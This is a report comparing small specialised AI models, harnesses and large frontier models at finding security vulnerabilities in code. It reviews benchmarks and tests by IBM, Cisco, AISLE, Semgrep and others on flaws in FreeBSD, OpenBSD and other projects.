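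The researchers started with an existing collection of security questions and answers covering 105 kinds of task. For each kind, experts used a language model to draft the steps a good answer should follow, then corrected the drafts. Software searched for supporting documents, and GPT-OSS-120B rewrote the short answers as full explanations in the prescribed steps. The researchers then trained the small models on the results, so the method combines distillation with fine-tuning.

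| Starting model | Before IBM's training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.0% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, for comparison | 80.0% | not trained |

Before the training, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was 20.6 points more accurate at classifying weaknesses than the 4-billion-parameter one. Afterwards, the difference was 4.9 points. The smallest model also slightly outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, which has about thirty times as many total parameters and had helped write its training material. For this task, suitable training made up for most of the disadvantage of being smaller.

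The advantage also held only on certain tasks. Averaged over nine security tests, IBM's smallest model scored 72.7%, behind GPT-OSS-120B at 74.2%. The 20-billion-parameter model improved on most of the tests but scored about a point lower on two.

Levi and colleagues traced much of the gain to how they prepared the training examples. The smallest model's average rose from 65.2% to 68.6% when it trained on the original examples, and to 72.7% when it trained on the rewritten ones. When a 400-billion-parameter Llama model did the rewriting, the average was 72.3%, so using a larger model for the rewriting did not improve the result.

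IBM's comparison with closed models is weaker. Its 20-billion-parameter model classified weaknesses better than GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and Google's Sec-Gemini v1, but those models had all come out by April 2025. The study provides good evidence of what training adds to a small model, but it shows very little about how that model compares with the leading closed models of late 2026.

### Antares and the search for flaws

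Cisco, which sells security products, tested its specialised models against a newer rival. *Antares* (Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues, 2026) describes three models, with 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, built to find which files in a program contain a known type of flaw.

Cisco began with IBM's general-purpose Granite models and fine-tuned them on a mixture of security reasoning (71.5%), records of searches through code (15.4%) and general research tasks. GPT-OSS-120B supplied the reasoning and research examples. Cisco then used reinforcement learning on complete programs with known flaws. The models could search and read files, and their reward rose the more closely the files they named matched the flawed ones.

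The test, VLoc Bench, has 500 tasks drawn from 290 real projects. Each model received a general description of a type of flaw and could run up to 15 commands before naming the files. The Granite models scored close to zero before fine-tuning, which raised the average F1 of the three sizes to 10.8%, 18.8% and 19.8%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 13.5%, 20.9% and 22.3%. Cisco ran every other model in the same harness.

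| Model | Total parameters | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | undisclosed | 31.0% | 22.1% | 22.9% |
| Antares-3B | 3 billion | 30.3% | 22.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | undisclosed | 30.5% | 21.1% | 22.1% |
| Antares-1B | 1 billion | 26.2% | 22.4% | 20.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 22.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | undisclosed | 19.0% | 15.3% | 15.2% |
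| Antares-350M | 350 million | 13.6% | 17.8% | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 9.5% | 6.2% | 6.9% |

Each figure is an average over the 500 tasks, so F1 can't be calculated from the precision and recall beside it. The differences between Antares-3B and the two GPT-5.5 settings are too small to rank them. Antares-3B also scored more than three times as high as GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher model for most of its fine-tuning data. Copying the teacher's answers can't explain that gap, so the practice in searching must have contributed a good deal.

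The models differed much more in running time and cost than in their scores. Antares-3B finished all 500 tasks in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar of rented computing. GPT-5.5 took about five hours and cost $141.

But the two models tied at a low level, each missing nearly four-fifths of the flawed files on average. Antares did best on very small projects. Its 1-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 84% on the 20 tasks with less than 100 kilobytes of code, but GPT-5.5 beat it on the 223 tasks with more than 10 megabytes. Vijay and colleagues conclude that large projects require reasoning about how a program fits together, as well as efficient searching. The sizes of the projects in a test can therefore determine which model wins, and the result on large projects is more relevant to companies with large codebases.

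Cisco also trained Antares with the same three tools and the same limit of about 15 steps that it used in the test, an advantage the general models didn't have. GPT-5 scored 4.8%, half as much as the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which is hard to explain by ability alone and suggests that practice with the setup mattered. The step limit wasn't the main obstacle, at least for GPT-5.5, since doubling it to 30 improved the results only modestly and raising it to 100 made them much worse.

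Cisco has kept Antares-3B, the model that tied with GPT-5.5, for internal use. It released the two smaller models, with access approved case by case (Constantin, 2026, *Cisco’s tiny open-weight AI hunts bugs, beating Gemini*). The strongest Antares model available outside Cisco is therefore the 1-billion-parameter version, which came within about two points of GPT-5.5.

### Removing the task from the training data

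Antares and IBM's models show the effect of adding examples of a task to the training data. In October 2026, Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

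Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, which confirms that examples of a task help. But the filtered model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Some relevant text may have passed the filter, and ordinary material on programming and networks teaches much of what an attacker needs to know. Even so, the result suggests that general skill at programming and reasoning accounts for most of a strong security score. That favours models with the best general training, and a small specialist model is limited by the general skill of its base model.

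Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) go further in *Condensing Law of Security Information*, claiming that beyond some size, more parameters make a model worse at security. They argue that a large model is so good at inferring what an input should have looked like that it internally corrects the anomaly it needs to report. In the Pythia family, whose models differ in size but share their training data, they found that the internal representations of normal and malicious inputs were closer together in larger models.

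That doesn't show that larger models detect fewer attacks, because a representation can keep a distinction even as the average distance shrinks. The evidence on performance comes from twelve models that differ in more than size. The proof also assumes that a model judges using only the corrected input, although it can normally use the original too. The hypothesis is interesting, but it is not yet a good reason to avoid large models. In both the Antares and IBM families, the larger specialists generally did better, though none was large enough to test whether performance peaks at a much greater size.

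### How far the results carry over

Most of these results come from companies with something to gain. Cisco and IBM tested their own models, and AISLE sells a product built on the idea that specialised systems perform better. A company can choose a task on which its model does well and publish only that comparison. The scores can still be accurate, but published successes overstate how often a specialist would match a large model on a task picked at random.

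A developer can also tune a model to a benchmark without intending to. Four of IBM's nine tests came from the same research group, and several draw on public catalogues of weaknesses and attack techniques that also supplied IBM's training material. The IBM models gained 16 to 31 points on classifying weaknesses, but only 3 to 9 on a more practical exercise, matching real threat reports to attack techniques. Both improvements were real, but the most striking result was a poor guide to how much the models improved elsewhere.

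A model trained for one task can do badly on a closely related one. CodeScout-14B, another model in Cisco's comparison, was trained with reinforcement learning to find the files responsible for ordinary bug reports. On the similar-sounding task of finding the files behind a security flaw, it scored 4.4%, below several general models and far below the much smaller Antares-350M. This failure doesn't seem inevitable, because Antares-3B, which wasn't trained on ordinary bug reports, came close to a 4-billion-parameter CodeScout model at locating the code they referred to. A buyer can't tell from a description of a model's training whether it will do well on a related task.

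Large and closed models can also be trained for specialised tasks. The security company Cantina's specialised model, apex-flash-1, has 321 billion parameters. Microsoft has put a specialised security model into its closed system, and Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, claim that the combination performs as well as leading models at half the cost. In *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash*, Microsoft says that the specialised model handles up to 90% of the system's tasks and the largest models take the exceptionally hard ones. Microsoft evidently thinks that training can replace size for most of the work, but not all of it.

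Closed developers are also improving their general training, perhaps faster than before. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how well its successive base models predict unseen code from inside the company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used this data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

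Better methods are a plausible cause, but OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, so an increase in size may also have contributed. If methods are responsible, the record supports the view that training matters more than parameter count. Even then, small open models may not catch up, because OpenAI can keep its methods private and apply them to models of any size. A specialist that ties with a closed model in August may be behind that model's successor by December, and the specialist's owner would then have to find a better base model and train it for the task.

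## The case that the surrounding software matters more than the model

Unlike a specialist model, a harness can stay in place when a better base model appears. AISLE, which sells a harness-based security system, argues that finding flaws now depends more on the harness than on the model, so a cheap model in well-designed software can do much of the work of an expensive one.

### AISLE's argument

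Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, divides security work into stages: scanning a codebase for the parts worth examining, detecting what is wrong with a piece of code, triaging the findings to separate real flaws from false alarms, and patching the real flaws. Attackers have a further stage, turning a flaw into a working attack. In Fort's view, these stages depend on model ability to very different degrees. Cheap models can do much of the detection when given the right code, but many fail at triage, and the largest models may keep a real lead in building attacks. The harness can make up for some of these weaknesses by choosing the code to examine and filtering the answers.

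The rest of the argument is about economics. The number of flaws a system finds depends on how well the model reasons with each token, but also on the price per token, the model's speed and the security expertise built into the harness. At list prices, $25 buys a million input tokens from Mythos Preview or 125 million from GPT-5.4 nano. A company can therefore have the cheaper model read every file, but has to be selective with the expensive one. Fort compares this to having "a thousand adequate detectives" search everywhere instead of one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look. He also points out that Anthropic used its own harness, in which the model ranked files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs and then worked down the list.

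Repeated readings by a cheap model help only if it can sometimes detect the flaw. If it detects a particular flaw in 5% of readings, and each reading is an independent chance, 50 readings will find the flaw 92% of the time, for less than half the price of one reading by Mythos Preview. Every extra reading can also produce a false alarm, so cheap scanning needs good triage.

In a later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort accepts that Mythos is almost certainly much more powerful in general, but maintains that AISLE matches it at finding flaws. He counts three public credits each for AISLE and Anthropic in FreeBSD, a free operating system. In an April 2026 release of the encryption library OpenSSL, he counts five for AISLE and one for Anthropic, for a flaw that both had reported. The projects themselves gave these credits, so they are good evidence that AISLE's product works,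 but they are weak evidence about model size because Fort doesn't specify which models AISLE used or how much effort either company put into each project.

### How nano-analyzer works

Fort, in *System Over Model* (April 2026), describes a more direct test. AISLE built a deliberately simple scanner called nano-analyzer and released its code. By default it uses GPT-5.4 nano for every stage:

1. **Briefing.** The model reads one file and writes a security briefing on it. The briefing covers what the file does, where untrusted input enters, which areas of memory have a fixed size and which values might be missing.
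2. **Scan.** A second request gives the model the file and the briefing, along with examples of common memory errors, and asks for suspected flaws.
3. **Triage.** The model reviews each suspected flaw sceptically over several rounds. The harness searches the rest of the codebase for text that could confirm or refute it, and a final request to a cheap model decides whether to keep the report.

The harness sends the model every file, many at a time, and the model never chooses which file to read next or runs any code. Much of the program's roughly 1,700 lines handles badly formatted answers, because GPT-5.4 nano couldn't reliably produce a valid list, even though it could spot a decades-old memory error. The prompts are tuned for memory errors in C and C++, so they supply expertise that a small model may lack.

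Fort first tried six models on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used as its main example. The file has 1,653 lines, and nothing in the input pointed to the faulty function. He then tried the same models on a flaw that AISLE had found in OpenSSL. He ran each model three times on each flaw.

| Model | Total parameters | FreeBSD flaw found | OpenSSL flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
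| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116.8 billion | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | undisclosed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | undisclosed | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | undisclosed | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

On a repaired copy of the FreeBSD file, only Qwen3-32B falsely reported the flaw, in one of three runs. Small open-weight models can therefore find this flaw in a long file, which is harder than recognising it in a single function. But three runs are too few to rank the models, because a model that succeeds in two of three could have a true success rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

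The OpenSSL results also come from a favourable case. Nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found earlier with its commercial system, and Fort chose the one it detected most reliably. Even then, only GPT-5.4 succeeded every time. There were some flaws that none of the six models found, and Fort expects this approach to miss most of the 15, along with many complex logic errors. AISLE's system found them all because it had a better harness or better models, but Fort's test can't show which.

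### Scanning a whole kernel

AISLE then ran nano-analyzer on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. The scan covered roughly 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines and took ten hours. Hundreds of reports passed the automatic triage. Fort's team sorted them by the pipeline's confidence score and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants.

Some of these findings were real. FreeBSD's maintainer for the affected component confirmed one previously unfixed bug and agreed to commit the fix. AISLE also reported a roughly 26-year-old memory error to FreeBSD's security team, which was still investigating its severity. Model fees came to less than $100 in total for this scan, a similar scan of another operating system and all the six-model tests.

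This is AISLE's best evidence, because nobody told the model where to look and the bugs were new. A small, cheap model can evidently do useful work in the first stage of a search. But Fort doesn't report how many of the 30 to 40 reports were real, and nobody knows how many flaws the kernel contains, so readers can't calculate the scan's precision or recall. The $100 also excludes the reviewers' time. And if the coding assistants ran on large models, as most do, a small model did the search and large models reviewed its findings. An independent tester, clearbluejar, ran nano-analyzer with local open-weight models and at first thought it had missed the known FreeBSD flaw.

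Other practitioners have reached similar conclusions. APNIC (2026), the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses, published a researcher's account of finding new flaws with a purpose-built workflow around Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1. This result supports using widely available models instead of restricted ones, but it isn't evidence for choosing small models over large ones. The security consultancy SRLabs has more direct evidence about size, from a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion total and about 3.8 billion active parameters. The model gave incomplete results when it received the whole job in one prompt. SRLabs staff then split the job into six small tasks with explicit file paths and search commands, which meant doing some of the searching themselves, and the model found three real flaws that much larger models had missed.

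### Semgrep's benchmark on access-control flaws

AISLE's tests concern memory errors. Semgrep, which sells a competing code scanner, has tested many more models on a different kind of flaw, the insecure direct object reference (IDOR). An application has this flaw if it lets a user reach a record by its identifier without checking that the user is entitled to it. For example, it may check that someone is logged in, or has access to a project, and then open a document without confirming that the document belongs to that project. The flaw is a missing check rather than a dangerous line of code, and the relevant code is often spread across several parts of the program.

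Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) reports results from August on four real codebases. Human reviewers had labelled 275 places in the code, of which 144 contained real flaws. Most models received the same prompt and searched the code themselves.

| Model | Weights | Recall | Precision | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 38.2% | 76.5% | $22.23 |
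| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 34.5% | 78.8% | $3.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | closed | 29.4% | 83.3% | $2.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 24.7% | 75.0% | $9.38 |
| Kimi K3, hosted by Fireworks | open | 24.4% | 76.3% | not given |
| Kimi K3, through OpenRouter | open | 21.8% | 76.5% | $8.62 |
| GLM 5.2 | open | 16.0% | 82.6% | $4.29 |
| Mythos, in Claude Security | closed | 13.9% | 80.0% | not given |

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws, and GLM 5.2, which anyone can download, beat it slightly on both measures. However, Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Claude Security, an Anthropic product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, while the other models had a prompt written specifically for IDORs. Semgrep also used a language model to score Mythos and fixed matching rules to score the others, and it found that the scoring method mattered enough to justify running the comparison again. The comparison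 is therefore some evidence of how well Claude Security finds IDORs, but very little evidence of how capable Mythos itself is.

Among the models that ran under the same conditions, the four with the highest recall were closed. Sol led Kimi K3 by less than one flaw, but Claude Opus 5 found about 20 more than Kimi K3 did. GLM 5.2 has roughly 750 billion total and 40 billion active parameters, and Kimi K3 is even larger, so the open-weight models in the table aren't small. Among OpenAI's models, however, the two cheaper ones found more flaws than Sol, the flagship, so the larger model did worse if price tier reflects size.

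These figures aren't very stable. In July, Luna's recall on Semgrep's IDOR benchmark was 19%, again without Semgrep's own harness. The change to 34.5%, whatever its cause, is larger than most of the differences between neighbouring models in the table.

Semgrep also ran Sol in three harnesses and found a 6.5-fold difference in recall. The highest recall in its report is 72.2%. This is presumably Sol's result in Semgrep Multimodal, the company's own product, in which case Sol's lowest was about 11%. Semgrep concludes that the harness is "a bigger lever than the model", but recall varied almost as much between models. With the plain prompt, it ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 38.2% for Claude Opus 5, a 5.7-fold difference.

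Semgrep Multimodal helps by narrowing the model's search. Semgrep (2026) explains in a separate comparison with Mythos that fixed rules trace a user-supplied value through the program, and the model judges whether the permission check covers the record the program finally opens. The model reads a few relevant functions instead of choosing from thousands. AISLE divides the work in a similar way, but it scans with a cheap model instead of ordinary program analysis.

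Results on the same kind of flaw also test the thousand-detectives argument. In July, Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) ran five models five times each on the hardest of its codebases, which contained 27 real flaws. The best single model found seven, and all five together found eight. No model found the other 19 in any run, and Semgrep Multimodal found only two of those. Semgrep chose this codebase because it was difficult, and none of the five was a tiny model scanning every file. Still, the models mostly missed the same flaws, and when that happens, more readings add very little.

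### Whether a better model gains as much

The choice of model can still matter when the harness has a strong effect. Suppose a small model finds 10% of flaws with a plain prompt and 40% in a good harness, while a large model finds 20% with the plain prompt. If the large model also reaches 40% in the harness, the difference in size no longer matters there. If it reaches 50%, the harness has helped both equally and the large model keeps its 10-point lead. If it reaches 70%, its lead grows to 30 points, and the choice of model matters more than it did without the harness.

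Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026) has data on six models that can be used to check whether the surrounding software matters more than the model. Each model ran with a guided prompt and basic tools for navigating the code, and again inside Semgrep Multimodal.

| Model | Recall, guided prompt | Recall, Semgrep Multimodal | Gain in points | Precision, before and after |
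|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0% | 73.0% | 48.0 | 88.0%, 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.0% | 65.0% | 46.0 | 86.0%, 58.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20.0% | 63.0% | 43.0 | 87.0%, 56.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.0% | 36.0% | 22.0 | 84.0%, 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0% | 32.0% | 11.0 | 91.0%, 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.6% | 30.1% | 7.5 | 68.4%, 59.5% |

The harness clearly matters, since recall rose by an average of 30 points when the models moved from the guided prompt to Semgrep Multimodal. But the gap between the best and worst models also widened, from 11 points to 43. Kimi K3 had the second-highest recall of the six models with the guided prompt and the lowest in Semgrep Multimodal, so a company that chose its model with a simple prompt and then bought the harness could easily have chosen badly.

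The average difference between the two harnesses accounts for nearly three-fifths of the variation in recall across these 12 results. Average differences between models account for about a quarter, and differences in how particular models respond to the better harness account for just under a fifth. Semgrep is therefore right that the harness had the larger effect on this task. The choice of model still matters to a buyer with a good harness, because the gaps between models are widest with the better harness.

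Sol's recall rose partly because it reported more suspected flaws. If the benchmark had the same 144 real flaws in July, Sol went from about 36 correct reports and 5 false alarms to about 105 correct reports and 93 false alarms. F1 accounts for both missed flaws and false alarms. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Sol raised it by 15 points with the guided prompt and by 14 in Semgrep Multimodal, so the newer model gained about as much from the harness as the older one. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) describes the company's own harness as improving "in lock step" with the models.

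Semgrep designed the harness and adapted it for Kimi K3 later, so Kimi K3's small gain may partly reflect a poor fit. The comparison also lacks a model that would run on a single 80 GB GPU. In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) included one of about that size, Nemotron Super 3, which has 120 billion parameters. It had an F1 of 18% with a plain prompt, against 39% for GLM 5.2, but Semgrep didn't report a result for it in the better harness.

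### Experiments that vary both

A factorial experiment runs every model in every harness, which separates the average effects of the model and the harness from the effects of particular pairings. Researchers have run such experiments on general programming and office work, and the results seem to conflict.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The simplest harness had no way to recover from errors, and the most elaborate checked the model's work at every step. Changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models. But Zhang and colleagues chose the models because they were closely matched, and limit their claim to models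 of comparable ability. The difference in ability between GPT-OSS-20B and Mythos is presumably much larger.

Studies with a wider range of models find that the model matters more than the harness. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran eight models, from GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on 54 benchmarks. They ran each model in a shared harness and in its developer's own harness. The range of model effects was 5.2 times the range of harness effects. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results from many teams and attributed 81% of the variation in ability on SWE-bench Verified to the model, 14% to the harness and 5% to the pairing of the two. On another benchmark the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

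Bulut's analysis also shows how uncontrolled comparisons can mislead. Of the 111 models on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, 93 appeared in only one harness. When Bulut included all of them, the harness seemed to account for 38% of the variation, but there was no good way to separate the effect of those 93 models from that of their harnesses. The 14% comes from 35 results in which every model had run in at least two harnesses, and with so few results the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Semgrep's result for Mythos has the same problem as the 93 models, since Mythos ran only in Claude Security.

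A good general-purpose harness may add little over another good one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared three mature, general-purpose programming harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. Switching harnesses changed the outcome on 13% of 45 difficult tasks, the same share as rerunning the same harness, while switching models changed 26%. The large gains come from replacing a very basic harness, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, or from building one for a single task, as Semgrep did.

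Liu and Han's study also includes small open-weight models and a leading closed one. Across harnesses and repeated runs, Qwen3.8-27B solved 14 to 20 of the difficult tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38, so no harness came close to closing the gap. The gap was smaller on 445 other tasks, where Qwen3.8-27B solved 70% to 79%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% to 95% of the 391 that it completed in all three harnesses.

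*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks. Depending on the harness, Qwen3.8-27B's average score ranged from 25.9 to 65.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 66.5 to 73.1. A poor harness lowered the small model's score far more, so people using small models have more reason to choose the harness carefully. But even in its best harness, Qwen scored slightly lower than Sol did in its worst.

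None of these experiments concerns security flaws, where a harness can do more of the work by choosing what the model reads. An experiment that could settle AISLE's claim would run GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B and Mythos each with a plain prompt, in nano-analyzer and in a harness like Semgrep's. All nine combinations would search the same codebases with known flaws, along with repaired copies, and be scored the same way. Anthropic would have to allow Mythos to run outside its own product. Each combination would need several runs to show whether the differences between harnesses are larger than the variation between repeated runs.

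The experiment should also include a harness that lets the model follow a problem from file to file, because nano-analyzer doesn't let a large model do this. Since AISLE's claim is about what a budget can buy, the experiment should compare the models twice, once with equal numbers of attempts and once with equal spending. If GPT-OSS-20B catches up with Mythos at equal spending and similar precision as the harness improves, AISLE is right. If both models improve but the gap remains, both the harness and the larger model are worth paying for.

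## Recognising a flaw in a given function and finding it in a codebase

AISLE and its critics disagree first about how much of the search had already been done when a model received the code. Someone who knows about a flaw can pick the right file, extract the right function and word the question to fit the flaw, and each step makes the model's task easier. The testers who tried models on Anthropic's published flaws took different numbers of these steps, and their results on the same two flaws range from complete success to almost complete failure.

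### AISLE's isolated-function tests

Fort gave eight models the one FreeBSD function that contains the flaw. He told them in the prompt that the function handles network data and that the incoming message sets the length of one field. Each model answered a single request without tools, and all eight found the flaw, including GPT-OSS-20B.

The flaw is a textbook memory error. The function can copy up to 400 bytes of data into a fixed-size block of memory that has only 96 bytes left, without checking that the data fits. A model only has to detect that this check is missing.

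The OpenBSD flaw went unnoticed for 27 years and depends on three facts about the code. The code tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived, but it checks only one end of a range that the other computer supplies. It compares positions using numbers that return to zero after reaching their maximum, and the comparison goes wrong when two numbers are very far apart. It can also empty a list and then try to use an entry that no longer exists. Each fact looks fairly harmless alone, so a model has to work out how they combine.

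Fort's prompt told the models to consider the second fact, the wraparound. Even with that hint, only GPT-OSS-120B recovered the whole chain.

| Model | Total parameters | AISLE's grade on the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116.8 billion | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | undisclosed | C+ |
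| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | C |
| Codestral 2508 | undisclosed | D |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | F |

GPT-OSS-120B beat two models with roughly six and nine times as many total parameters, so size didn't determine the ranking. But the three smallest models of known size all failed to recover the chain. Each grade comes from one answer that AISLE marked itself, which is too little evidence to separate models ranked next to each other.

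The models' ranking changed again in a third test, on a short Java program that looks flawed but is safe. GPT-OSS-20B traced the data correctly, while GPT-OSS-120B and most of the OpenAI and Anthropic models reported a flaw. Fort concludes that no model is consistently best at security work. However, the program comes from a well-known public benchmark, and Fort thinks large models have almost certainly seen it in training.

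Fort describes the results on isolated functions as an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The tests also didn't require the models to build a working attack. Epoch AI found the clearest advance in building attacks, with Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on a set of benchmarks that mostly measure that skill.

### The same two flaws in a whole file

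Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models were asked plainly to find a vulnerability, first with the whole file and then with only the function that contained it. Each model had eight attempts at each version of each flaw, for a total of 160 runs. Semgrep had an interest in showing that models struggle without help narrowing the search, because its own scanner does this first.

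In the table, a FreeBSD run counts as a success if the model's main finding was the flawed function. An OpenBSD run counts as a success if the main finding included at least two of the three facts. The counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results, which differ slightly from its published totals.

| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function only | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function only |
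|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6-plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The models succeeded 3 times in 80 when given the whole file and 64 times in 80 when given only the function. The models were the same in both conditions, so their size or training can't explain the difference. Even the whole-file condition gave them a good deal of help, because Semgrep had already chosen the right file from the many thousands in each operating system.

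When given the OpenBSD function, Semgrep's much larger models usually noticed the missing check and the missing list entry, but they identified the wraparound in only 4 of 40 runs. In one of those, DeepSeek R1 then called the code safe. AISLE's hint was therefore valuable, because it pointed to the wraparound. Most of AISLE's models still failed with the hint, which makes GPT-OSS-120B's answer an achievement.

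Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the nature of the FreeBSD bug every time they received only the function. Semgrep's headline, that no model found either flaw without "extremely revealing hints", is therefore too strong for FreeBSD. No run earned Semgrep's top score, which required the exact size limit or the size of the overflow, but a developer could fix the bug without either figure.

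None of the five models is known to be small. DeepSeek R1 is far too large for a single GPU, and the sizes of the three closed models are undisclosed. Semgrep calls Qwen 3.6-plus open-source but gives neither its size nor a source for its weights, and it is unclear whether anyone can download it. The experiment is good evidence about narrowing, but it can't show whether small models lose more than large ones when given a whole file to read.

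### Reading a file in pieces

A harness can narrow the input without knowing where the flaw is by splitting the file and having the model examine every piece. Vidoc Security tested this approach with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. Vidoc, which sells a product that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, argues that access to a restricted model matters less than the workflow around the model.

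The test used opencode, an open-source programming agent. The model under test first read the file and planned how to divide it into chunks. The harness then started a separate agent for each chunk, assigned it specific lines to focus on and let it open any other file to check a suspicion. In the FreeBSD test, the model divided the file into 42 chunks, and the flawed function was in the thirtieth, which covered 58 of the file's 1,653 lines.

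| Software with the flaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 3 of 3 runs |
| Botan, an encryption library | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 3 of 3 runs |
| OpenBSD | found in 3 of 3 runs | found in 0 of 3 runs |
| FFmpeg, a video program | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL, an encryption library | partial | partial |

Vidoc counted a flaw as found if the model identified the same root cause or an equivalent one, and used "partial" for informative failures. In wolfSSL, the closest run flagged a missing check in the right place but misidentified the rule the code broke.

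Vidoc's result is closer to a real search than AISLE's because the models chose the chunks themselves. But Vidoc knew which file to examine, and its Botan prompt named a second file that the agent could consult. Vidoc doesn't say who picked that second file. Scanning a file cost up to $30, and even at a tenth of that price, scanning all of the FreeBSD kernel's roughly 35,000 files would cost over $100,000. Vidoc also doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other 41 FreeBSD chunks.

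### Nine flaws with only the file named

An independent developer tested a wider range of models in *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*. The developer collected nine flaws that Mythos had found and restored each program to its state before the fix. A harness then gave each model one file to review, with basic tools and access to the rest of the code, but no description of what to look for.

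The developer included a flaw in the test only if Claude Opus could recognise it when pointed straight at it. Several models could identify all nine flaws when told where to look and what to look for. When told only which file to search, the best models found four. This directly measures the gap between recognising flaws and finding them, although the models still didn't have to choose the file.

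GPT-5.5 and the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 were among the models that found four flaws. However, most models had one run per flaw, while Gemma 4 had extra attempts because the software running it kept crashing. It found three flaws in the seven cases it completed, and the fourth while the developer was adjusting the settings to finish the other two. That fourth flaw was hard, and only Opus had found it before.

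The tie is encouraging for small open-weight models, but nine flaws are too few to establish that Gemma 4 equals GPT-5.5. A model that finds four of the nine could have a true success rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%. The developer also expects other models would have done better with a few more attempts.

### Why the tests disagree

The four tests differ in almost everything except where they got their flaws.

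| Test | Code the model reviewed | Guidance | Runs per flaw | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | one function | context, plus a hint for OpenBSD | 1 at first | the overflow, or a grade |
| Semgrep | a file or one function | plain request to find the vulnerability | 8 | the main finding |
| Vidoc | every chunk of one file | line range, and a request for real issues only | 3 | the same root cause |
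| *Will It Mythos?* | one file, with access to others | plain request | usually 1 | an accurate description |

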